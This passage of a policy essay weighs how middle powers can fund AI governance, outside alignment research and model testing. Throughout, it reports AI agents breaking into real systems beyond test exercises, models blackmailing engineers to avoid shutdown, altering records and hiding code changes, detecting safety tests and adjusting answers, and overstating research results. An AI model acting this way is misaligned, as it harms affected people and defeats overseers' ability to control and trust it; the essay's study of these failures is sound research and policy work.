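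OpenAI told Boone that since the incident it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. This is the best evidence so far of a developer changing its conduct, but it comes from a spokesperson answering a lawsuit. It is also unclear what caused the changes. OpenAI published its detailed report on 26 August, two days after the EU's first requests and Alabama's announcement, but such a report must have taken weeks to prepare. Bad publicity, anxious customers and its own engineers' alarm also gave the company reasons to change.

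The incident also tests the claim that useful methods exist but are not being used. If Bonta is right, ordinary precautions, such as better isolation and someone watching the logs, would have prevented much of the harm, and a law could have required them. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained to KQED that OpenAI did not know how to stop its models from doing the same thing again. A regulator could not have told the company how either, because finding out requires technical research.

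### Whether middle powers can steer development

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates outside the US and China should stop trying to influence how companies in those two countries build AI. Leicht counts the EU among the powers that cannot influence this. The essay's two main claims are that such attempts fail and that they do damage.

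Leicht accepts that the rules on general-purpose models are the best part of the AI Act and that the code of practice is an effective way to apply them, but has doubts about enforcement. Once a rule becomes a significant burden, a developer can use its economic weight and ask the US administration for help to escape it. In the inequality above, *p* falls as *c* rises, so the EU is least likely to enforce the rules that would change most. International agreements are even weaker, because the UN cannot act against the wishes of a major power. Leicht adds that such foreign regulation works best while few politicians are paying attention, as happened with Europe's data-protection law. AI and the regulation of American technology companies are now both major political issues.

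Leicht says the damage occurs in both the US and the middle powers. American advocates of AI safety have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European rules. In the middle powers, advocates ask governments to use their scarce influence over the US on a global cause, and some have hesitated to support new European data centres and models for fear of adding another competitor to the AI race. Officials then stop listening to them on subjects where they could help. Because the movement has few capable people and limited money, Leicht thinks it cannot take on national work on top of what it already does.

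Events since January count partly against the first claim. The Commission's powers took effect on schedule, and it used them within a month. It also announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies. American anger does not always deter Brussels. But a request for documents places little burden on a developer, and Leicht's prediction concerns far more demanding orders. A better test would be the Commission telling OpenAI to change how it contains its models, or keeping one off the market.

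Campaigners who want the EU to use its market draw the opposite conclusion from the same politics. Before the powers took effect, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to the Commission's leaders, urging them to enforce the Act with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". On this view, *p* depends on what the Commission does early on, and if it waits for a quieter moment, companies will learn that they can ignore it.

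Leicht also doubts that the AI Act's transparency rules add enough to SB 53 to justify the effort that went into them. The break-in has weakened that point. SB 53 did not cover it, but the AI Office is now asking questions about it, and a company can be fined for refusing to answer them. How much the EU has gained depends on whether the Act covers models still in testing, which is unsettled.

None of this helps a country acting alone outside the EU very much. A developer that would accept a costly rule to keep its European customers might well leave a market the size of New Zealand's. For a member state such as the Netherlands, the best place to influence developers is probably Brussels, where the AI Office had only 34 people in its regulation and compliance team in July. A Dutch expert lent to that team would help apply a law backed by a billion-dollar penalty, whereas drafting a national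 statute in The Hague would mostly duplicate existing rules.

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed that middle powers act together. As Leicht describes the plan, the coalition would try to influence how the great powers develop AI, partly by threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in an allied country. In a coalition, no member would have to face retaliation alone. The members could also combine their positions in the chip supply chain, which Leicht agrees give some countries "real leverage".

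Leicht objects that every member would have a strong reason to defect. If ten countries agreed to withhold chipmaking equipment and materials from American firms, the US could offer any one of them a trade deal and guaranteed access to the best models in return for leaving. Each departure would weaken the coalition and make the next country more willing to take the offer. Members also couldn't stop partway through the plan and keep part of the benefit. Leicht praises the plan's authors for honesty about what it would take to stop American development from outside, but sees those requirements as a reason not to try. A more modest coalition that shared test results or bought AI services jointly would give its members less reason to leave, but would put much less pressure on the US.

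The claim about damaged credibility rests mostly on Leicht's reading of the political mood, and some American evidence points the other way. The Republican attorneys general of Alabama and Pennsylvania have both joined the demands on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* confirms Pennsylvania's involvement. If European lobbying had discredited AI safety concerns among American conservatives, these two would have had an easy excuse to stay out. But they are enforcing American law after an attack on an American company, and might still resent a foreign regulator doing the same.

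Some people in the middle powers have welcomed the argument. A Canadian who started an online discussion of the essay wrote that, until then, the only way to contribute had seemed to be getting a very competitive job at an American organisation. Leicht thinks many able people are in this position and wants training programmes to give them projects about their own countries. This matters to a national funder even if Leicht is wrong about Brussels, because people who emigrate can no longer advise the government at home.

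### Governance work that needs no power over developers

If Leicht is right, a middle power should still spend on governance, but should aim instead for resilience, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and accidents it could not prevent. Leicht expects criminals to target the populations of rich middle powers early, because those countries' governments have paid less attention to AI and may be slow to build defences. Resilience also has a political advantage, because a government that cannot regulate the models can do little except protect its own systems, and defence budgets in Europe and East Asia are already growing.

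Protection against misuse starts with fixing the weaknesses that attackers can reach. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox, for example, exploited the delay between a programmer writing a fix and users installing it. A government can shorten that delay in its own hospitals and ministries by setting a deadline for installing urgent fixes, paying for the staff to meet it and checking a sample of machines. It can also require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. A government can take these measures without an AI developer's consent, and they would still be useful if a different company's model became the main threat.

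Incident response looks more urgent since the summer. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. A health ministry in that position has to notice the intrusion, cut it off, preserve the logs, work out that an AI agent was responsible, find someone at the developer who can stop it, and tell the patients. Most governments have a cybersecurity agency for the early steps. They probably lack an agreed contact at each large developer and investigators who can recognise an agent's activity in the logs.

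Where organisations already have to report data breaches, officials could simply add a question to the form about whether an AI agent was involved. The duty to report would fall on victims inside the country, so officials would not have to enforce a rule against a company abroad. This would also have produced a report in July, when Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

Under procurement rules, a ministry can ask an AI supplier to agree by contract to share test results, report serious incidents within a fixed time, keep records of what its agents do, and let the ministry suspend the service without a penalty. A supplier that breaks these terms loses the contract, so the government does not need a new law or a case against a foreign company. The US government would also find it harder to object to a customer's terms than to a fine. A large developer may refuse special terms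 for a small ministry. In that case, several governments could use the same contract, or the ministry could run an open-weight model on its own computers, although it would then have to do the safety checks itself.

Leicht's own programme goes well beyond these tasks. In another essay, Leicht advises middle powers to find the parts of their economies that AI will need, such as chipmaking equipment, robotics or industrial data, and to use them to bargain for access to models and for protection. This may be good economic policy, but it is a less obvious use of a small safety budget, because economics ministries already employ many people on industrial strategy and one more would add little. Leicht would reply that few of those people take very advanced AI seriously, and that poor, frightened countries could destabilise the world while such AI is being built. That is a reason to place an AI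 specialist in an economics ministry, though perhaps not to pay for the strategy itself.

How far resilience can replace influence over developers depends on which risks a funder worries about most. Faster security fixes and better incident response would limit the harm from criminals and from accidents like the one in July. They would do little against a system that was far more capable than its overseers and had permanently escaped their control. A funder who fears that outcome most has to either try to change developers' conduct by law, which is unlikely to succeed, or look for technical methods that developers would want to use.

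## What technical alignment research can contribute from outside the leading AI companies

The main reason to pay for technical research first is that a law can require only safeguards that somebody knows how to build, and nobody can yet reliably train an agent that would never try to escape a test environment. Research can also shorten the time governments have to wait for evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed.

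Technical research also suits countries with little power over developers. If a group in Portugal published a cheap way to make models more honest, developers in California and Hangzhou could start using it the same week. Published research is also harder for a new government to undo than a law, because the government cannot withdraw a paper that other researchers have already read. But a minister can still cancel a grant before the work is finished, and a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's.

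### How much remains unsolved

In 2025, Anthropic researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

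The obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, cut the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on new examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

In the most efficient training data, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself was tempted. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved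 AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These gains are real, but in the same study, training directly on temptation scenarios improved scores on similar tests without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic had trained its commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly in this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer could therefore improve its published results without fixing most of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they write that aligning superintelligent AI is "still an unsolved problem".

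Later evidence supports that caution. Anthropic researchers found agents altering records and hiding changes to code in new simulated workplaces, even though newer models had largely stopped blackmailing people in the original test. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026 for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which came from a few carefully built datasets and a limited set of tests.

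Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who supervise a model by reading its written reasoning will therefore miss more. The team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity.

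METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

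Safety that depends on a model's limited abilities will not last if those abilities keep growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. An auditor or regulator would have the same difficulty, which is another argument for doing research before making rules.

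Experts disagree about how hard the rest of the problem is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. A commenter on sammyboiz's forum post *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* was more optimistic. Writing when GPT-4 was still a leading model, the commenter argued that models didn't resist being switched off, so the older theories behind the worry had failed. The blackmail experiments have since weakened that argument.

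The same commenter argued that governance should concentrate on misuse by criminals and on preventing war if alignment is easy, and on buying time if it is very hard. The value of outside technical research also depends on how hard alignment is. The companies will probably solve an easy problem without public money, and a few more university groups will not solve a nearly impossible one in time, so extra research is worth most between these extremes. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that alignment is in this middle range, because careful work made a large difference but left much unsolved.

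### Which research needs a developer

Some investigations are possible only inside a company. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real computer systems. That search had missed some records, and according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. A university could not have done this because it would not have had the records.

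Outsiders also find it hard to trace a commercial model's behaviour to its cause. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 had misbehaved largely because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. They could reach that conclusion because they knew what was in the training data. Similarly, only a developer can check whether a new method still works after its next model has been fully trained.

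Theoretical research doesn't require the leading companies' records or computers. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, which guides the institute's Alignment Project grants, covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The institute invites researchers from many disciplines and orders the topics roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. For example, suppose two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who understands less than either. A mathematician doesn't need access to any company's model to study when the honest system would win.

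A university can also run many experiments with open-weight models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes experiments in which each attempt to fix a model took about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200 processor, so a single processor could complete nearly fifty attempts a day. The work took place in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, but many public laboratories could afford this much computing.

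Replication would be an especially good use of such a laboratory. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may work differently on other companies' models, and call for tests across laboratories. A group in Lisbon could try the ethical-advice training on several open-weight models and see whether the gains appear there too. A negative result would also be valuable, because other developers would then know not to rely on the method.

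Designing tests mostly takes ingenuity. MASK, an honesty test that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, first records a model's answer to a factual question when the model has no reason to lie, then puts it under pressure to say something else. If the two answers conflict, the model has been dishonest, whereas a model that gives the same wrong answer both times is only mistaken. Anyone who can send questions to a model can run a test like this.

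### What outside teams have found

The UK's AI Security Institute has shown how much a government team can discover with access to a frontier model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%, but even 11% would be alarming.

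The institute published its findings on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic responded to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed this incident and the company's own to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra writes that Anthropic also reported slowing part of its training to improve safety. The institute's findings were not the only cause, since Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own five days before the institute published. The institute also no longer leaves internet access on by default.

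A team that included researchers from the same institute, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tried to make open-weight models safer by removing text about biological threats from the training data (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, far more than models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering did no visible damage to their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, so a model with a search tool would need other protection.

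This is closer to preventing misuse than to giving a model good aims, but it offers a safeguard that users of open-weight models cannot easily remove. The evidence of adoption is mixed. OpenAI released open-weight models the same month, having already filtered some of the same kind of material from their training data, so it had reached the idea independently. The outside team contributed a public experiment that any developer could check and copy.

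There is clearer evidence that developers use outsiders' tests. PrivaCI-Bench, a 2025 test from a group led by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses laws, court cases and privacy policies to test whether models can tell proper uses of personal information from improper ones. The group found that models could usually identify who was sharing what with whom, but were less good at judging whether the law allowed it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists PrivaCI-Bench among the tests that the company's AI agents used when they trained models to respect privacy, and Chen and colleagues name MASK as a benchmark for deception. This shows that a leading company can use an outside test without a law or contract requiring it, though it does not prove that any commercial model has changed.

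### Access, duplicated effort and people who leave

In a forum post, sammyboiz sets out the sceptics' case that outsiders have less to offer because the most advanced models are available only inside the leading companies, and that a company in a race may ignore a safeguard that takes time and money.

Even a well-connected evaluator such as METR can have limited access. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model through Anthropic's servers. METR used five tasks, worked unpaid and gave Anthropic the chance to edit its summary. For the October review of misalignment risk, METR's staff saw only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

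Access has since improved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access for the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But most of what evaluators learn can remain secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Other researchers can read METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning.

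In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is not a real check on the company, because the evaluator METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. A government institute could have legal powers and stricter rules on conflicts of interest, but few countries have provided them.

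Lack of access to unreleased models is a good reason for a small country not to fund safety research on them without a firm agreement with a developer. It is a much weaker reason to avoid theory, test design or experiments on open-weight models. Companies may also ignore useful safeguards, but a developer is more likely to adopt a dataset of three million tokens than one of 85 million. Outside researchers can therefore make adoption more likely by reducing the resources a known method needs.

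Companies also pay for a good deal of alignment research. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, its team develops training methods, tests models for honesty and harmlessness in many circumstances, and studies how to manage unexpected behaviour. A public grant for the same work might bring a result forward by only a few weeks. Public money should do more good where companies have little reason to spend, such as on independent replication, tests whose results could embarrass every developer, and safeguards for models that anyone can download.

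Long-term research may be another gap. Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to problems it can address within 18 months, and Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains. If companies concentrate on the near future, universities could take on questions that take longer to answer. But they should not just continue the work that companies have dropped. Anthropic's team found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and a university with fewer people and computers would need a new idea.

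A country may also pay to train researchers who then leave for a leading company, which can offer higher salaries and better models. Good figures on these departures are scarce. Amodei would probably not regard the departures as a loss to the world. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argues that a company's responsible practices influence the rest of the industry far more when it is at the frontier. As the head of such a company, he has an obvious interest in believing this, but some researchers may have more influence there. A Portuguese graduate who improved Claude's training, for example, could affect more people than one who stayed in Lisbon.

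The Portuguese government would still have lost an adviser, so a ministry can accept far fewer departures than a philanthropic funder that cares only about worldwide risk. The ministry can keep more researchers by choosing subjects they can study well at home, because a researcher who needs unreleased models to make progress has the strongest reason to leave.

### Whether alignment research speeds up AI

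Sammyboiz's other main objection is that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. The post cites Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, who begged researchers to stop publishing work on the inner workings of models. The concern is reasonable. A model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell, and the revenue helps fund the next one. An engineer who understands why a network fails may also learn how to make it stronger. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence shows that developers also believe published details can help their rivals.

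Suppose that researchers need to solve alignment before AI reaches some dangerous level of ability. A project might bring the solution *s* days closer and the dangerous level *c* days closer. It improves the chance of finishing in time only if

*s* > *c*.

Defenders of alignment research often reply that a small academic group can hardly accelerate an industry with vast budgets. Critics can fairly ask why the same group should make any difference to safety. The best answer is that the safety field is far smaller, with only about 600 full-time technical workers in the 2025 count. One good paper can therefore add noticeably to what the field knows, while adding very little to the effort to make models more capable.

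That answer works better for some subjects than others. A new test for deception should have a large *s* and a small *c*. A general method for making agents complete long tasks more reliably could easily have the reverse, even if its inventors call it alignment. A funder can ask applicants whether a developer with no interest in safety would want the result. If the answer is clearly yes, the developer can pay for it. In doubtful cases, the funder can let the researchers share their findings with a few developers and safety institutes before deciding whether to publish, although everyone else then benefits less from the work.

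### When AI does the research

Training a researcher takes years, and AI systems are already doing part of the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

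AI systems have also become good at deciding which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended research tasks. Both groups designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent carried out the work for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

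Inventing a new method seems to be harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that models can invent methods.

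The experiment by Chen and colleagues is the most relevant to a funder because it concerned alignment itself. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix, including deception and flattery. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and used the test scores to improve it. The best methods also worked on a test the AI had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the AI the humans' ideas as a starting point did not improve its results.

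The humans might have done better with weeks instead of hours. Even so, a country should hesitate to train a large group of people to raise scores on public safety tests, since a rented model may soon do that better. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark could show whether a fix had worked. They distinguish such failures from problems where a person has to judge the result, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. On problems of that second kind, an automated researcher could make a mistake that nobody notices. The inflated write-ups in Epoch AI's study show that this is a practical concern.

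As AI produces more research, a country will benefit more from people who can choose a problem worth solving, invent a test that a model cannot easily game, and notice when an impressive result is wrong. Most of them will need to have done research themselves, so a country that wants experts later has to keep training beginners. It can get some experts sooner by retraining experienced people from other fields. A statistician or security engineer who retrains for six months will be useful well before a student who begins a four-year doctorate now, and the work may have changed greatly by the time that student finishes.

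Budgets will also have to change. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $528,000 over 220 working days, which is several times what most public laboratories pay a scientist a year. A national group that spends its whole grant on salaries may be unable to afford the tools that make company researchers productive, so it may do better with four researchers and a large computing budget than with ten researchers and almost no computing budget.

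Automation also affects the choice between technical and governance work, though less simply. A model can draft a regulation as well as run an experiment, but it can't take legal responsibility for a decision or negotiate with a foreign ministry for a government. That favours some governance posts over routine technical ones. But if AI systems do most of the research on how to control AI systems, a government will also need its own people who can judge whether that research is sound, and the country may have none left if it waits until the companies have automated the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

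## Testing and verification work that serves both aims

Technical AI governance is technical work that aims to show what a model can do, or what a company is doing with it, without changing the model. This work makes rules workable. A law against releasing models that could run a serious cyberattack requires a way to test for that ability, and two countries that agree to limit the training of new models each need a way to check on the other. Alignment researchers need some of the same tools, since they can't make a model more honest without measuring how often it lies. A country with few posts to fill might therefore hope to pursue both aims with the same people.

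### Testing a model before release

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether an unreleased model could break into a company's network without expert help. It first needs lawyers to negotiate an access agreement with the developer. The two sides have to settle what kind of access the institute gets and for how long, how each will protect its secrets, and whether the developer can block publication. In August 2026, the White House discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with closed models that pose serious national security risks, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026).

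The team then writes down which decision the test will inform and exactly what it will measure. For example, an engineer can test whether a model "can get from an employee's laptop to the customer database of a simulated company", but "can hack" is too vague. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to do this before they choose any test. They should also check that the test is hard enough to separate strong models from weaker ones, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the questions in training.

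Next, engineers try to draw out the model's full ability by adjusting its instructions and how long it reasons, because a badly worded instruction can make a capable model look weak. But if they keep adjusting until the score on the final tasks looks good, they will overstate what the model can do. The guidance therefore suggests using two to five tasks for a first look and 70–80% of the tasks for adjusting the settings, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run.

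The final run begins with a small trial to catch software faults. The team saves complete logs and reads a sample of them, looking for cheating (such as finding the answers online) and for signs that the model detected the test. Such signs are common in some models. Neo Research, a testing lab in Singapore, scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 60% on a measure of detecting a test and adjusting its answers, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. A model can also detect a test without showing it in its output, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that.

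Somebody also has to work out what the score means. When the UK institute tested an unreleased OpenAI model on a simulated corporate network, the model completed the attack in two of ten attempts, Money Today reports. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

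1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, an attacker would have an 89% chance of getting in within ten attempts. A minister who hears only "20%" could badly underestimate the danger.

Finally, the institute shows the developer a draft, corrects any errors and decides what to publish. According to AISI's summary, Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and methods but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. The developer can use the finding to decide whether to delay the model or add protection, and even a government with no power over the release can use it to decide how urgently hospitals need to install security fixes.

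The whole job takes a negotiator, several machine-learning engineers, a specialist in the risk being tested (here a professional hacker), someone good at statistics and someone who can explain the result to officials. A small team can combine some of these roles, but it will struggle without the risk specialist.

### Checking what a developer is running

A test result applies only to the version tested. The developer could later retrain the model or remove a safeguard, and customers might not notice. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a research meeting, proving which version is running looks feasible with current methods and would also have commercial value. Anthropic has promised a prototype that "signs" a model's outputs so that others can trace them to the model.

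The problem is harder when the two sides are rival states and the question is what an entire data centre is doing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and a technical proposal called *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* both rely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Any change to the data produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the data. A check built on these proposals would go roughly as follows:

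1. The developer declares what its computers are doing, such as answering customers' questions with a particular model.
2. Engineers attach recording devices called network taps to every cable that carries information in or out of the data centre. The taps compute hashes of the traffic. The auditor receives only the hashes, because the traffic itself contains customers' data and business secrets.
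3. Later, the auditor picks some records at random. The developer has to send the original data to a secure facility, where a matching hash proves that nobody has altered it.
4. The facility repeats the sampled work with the declared model and compares the results. If they differ and the developer cannot explain why, the auditor tells the regulator or treaty body.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a developer has falsified a fraction *f* of its records, the chance that *n* random checks will include at least one false record is

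1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 10,000 is false, the auditor needs about 30,000 checks for the same chance. Checking records therefore works better against a secret training run, which would probably take up a good share of a data centre's work, than against a brief misuse.

Repeating the computation in the last step is the hardest part. Two honest runs of the same model can give slightly different results because of small software and hardware variations. One objection published with *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is that exact repetition works for a single model in a demonstration but would require rebuilding the software of an entire fleet, and would slow honest work as much as cheating. An auditor could accept near matches instead, but a cheat might then hide something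 within the permitted difference.

According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, adding up a company's computing power would be much simpler but would reveal little about covert development. Even perfect taps cannot reveal an undeclared data centre, so intelligence agencies and officials who track chip sales have to find it.

Verification requires electrical engineers, cryptographers and specialists in data-centre security, as well as diplomats who can negotiate the installation of monitoring taps. A ministry can use it to check whether it is still using the model its testers approved, and a government can use it to check whether a treaty partner is complying. No treaty yet requires such checks, so a country that funds the technology now is betting that a future one will.

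### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore has specialised in testing partly because it cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, told researchers in May that the country would not try to do so and would concentrate on trust. As Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* points out, Singapore's laws cannot change how companies abroad build frontier models. But Singapore can decide what evidence a local bank or hospital should have before using one.

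Teo announced a scheme to accredit testing firms on 18 May 2026. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes the scheme, which is due to open in the third quarter of the year. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, will check each firm's technical skill against official testing guidance and review its finances and track record. Firms pay no fee but must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation lasts 12 months, so firms have to keep up as the methods change.

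The foundation acknowledges that accreditation shows a firm is competent within a stated scope but does not guarantee that the AI systems it tests are safe. The firm's tests also won't cover changes to those systems or new risks that arise after testing.

The programme builds on a testing "sandbox" that had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). In one case, a testing firm checked a chatbot that helps junior doctors at Changi General Hospital look up drug doses and treatment guidelines. This kind of testing benefits patients and trains local testers, but it provides little evidence about whether the underlying model could escape human control.

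The Singapore AI Safety Hub, which is separate from the state's institute, works on the second procedure. It began as a co-working and events space and has since built a prototype for verifying inference, the running of a trained model. The prototype attracted attention at the 2026 World AI Conference in China. The hub's job advertisement, *Verification Lead*, describes a role that involves choosing which verification problems to pursue, turning ideas into prototypes, managing engineers and explaining the trade-offs to policymakers. The work includes methods for repeating AI computations and attempts to find security flaws in verification designs. The advertisement suggests that the hub is still choosing the programme's direction and is some way from a product an arms inspector could use.

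South Korea has tied testing to public money. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five groups of companies to build Korean AI models, with about 200 billion won ($136 million) for processors, data and staff. The ministry planned to assess the groups every six months and drop one each time, leaving two finalists by the first half of 2027, according to The Korea Times (2025). A representative of the Korea AI Safety Institute told a conference panel that the institute tests all these models for performance and safety on the same six-month cycle. The institute's page, *AI Safety Assessment*, describes its general duties, such as building tests for weapons risks and evasion of human control, but not the cycle.

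In January 2026 the ministry removed two teams from the contest, led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. The criteria described in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) concern originality, including whether a team had trained its model from scratch and whether foreign licences could restrict it. They do not show that the ministry has removed any team because of a safety result. Still, the ministry could use the contest to make the next round of funding depend on fixing a dangerous fault, a power that most testing bodies lack.

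Korea has much less influence over other models. Money Today found that by August Korea's institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all after release, and that the country had no legal channel for obtaining one earlier. But the institute has become more open about its results. In January 2025 its director planned to keep them confidential, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* reports that in December 2025 the institute published its first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kanana Essence 1.5.

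### What the international network has agreed

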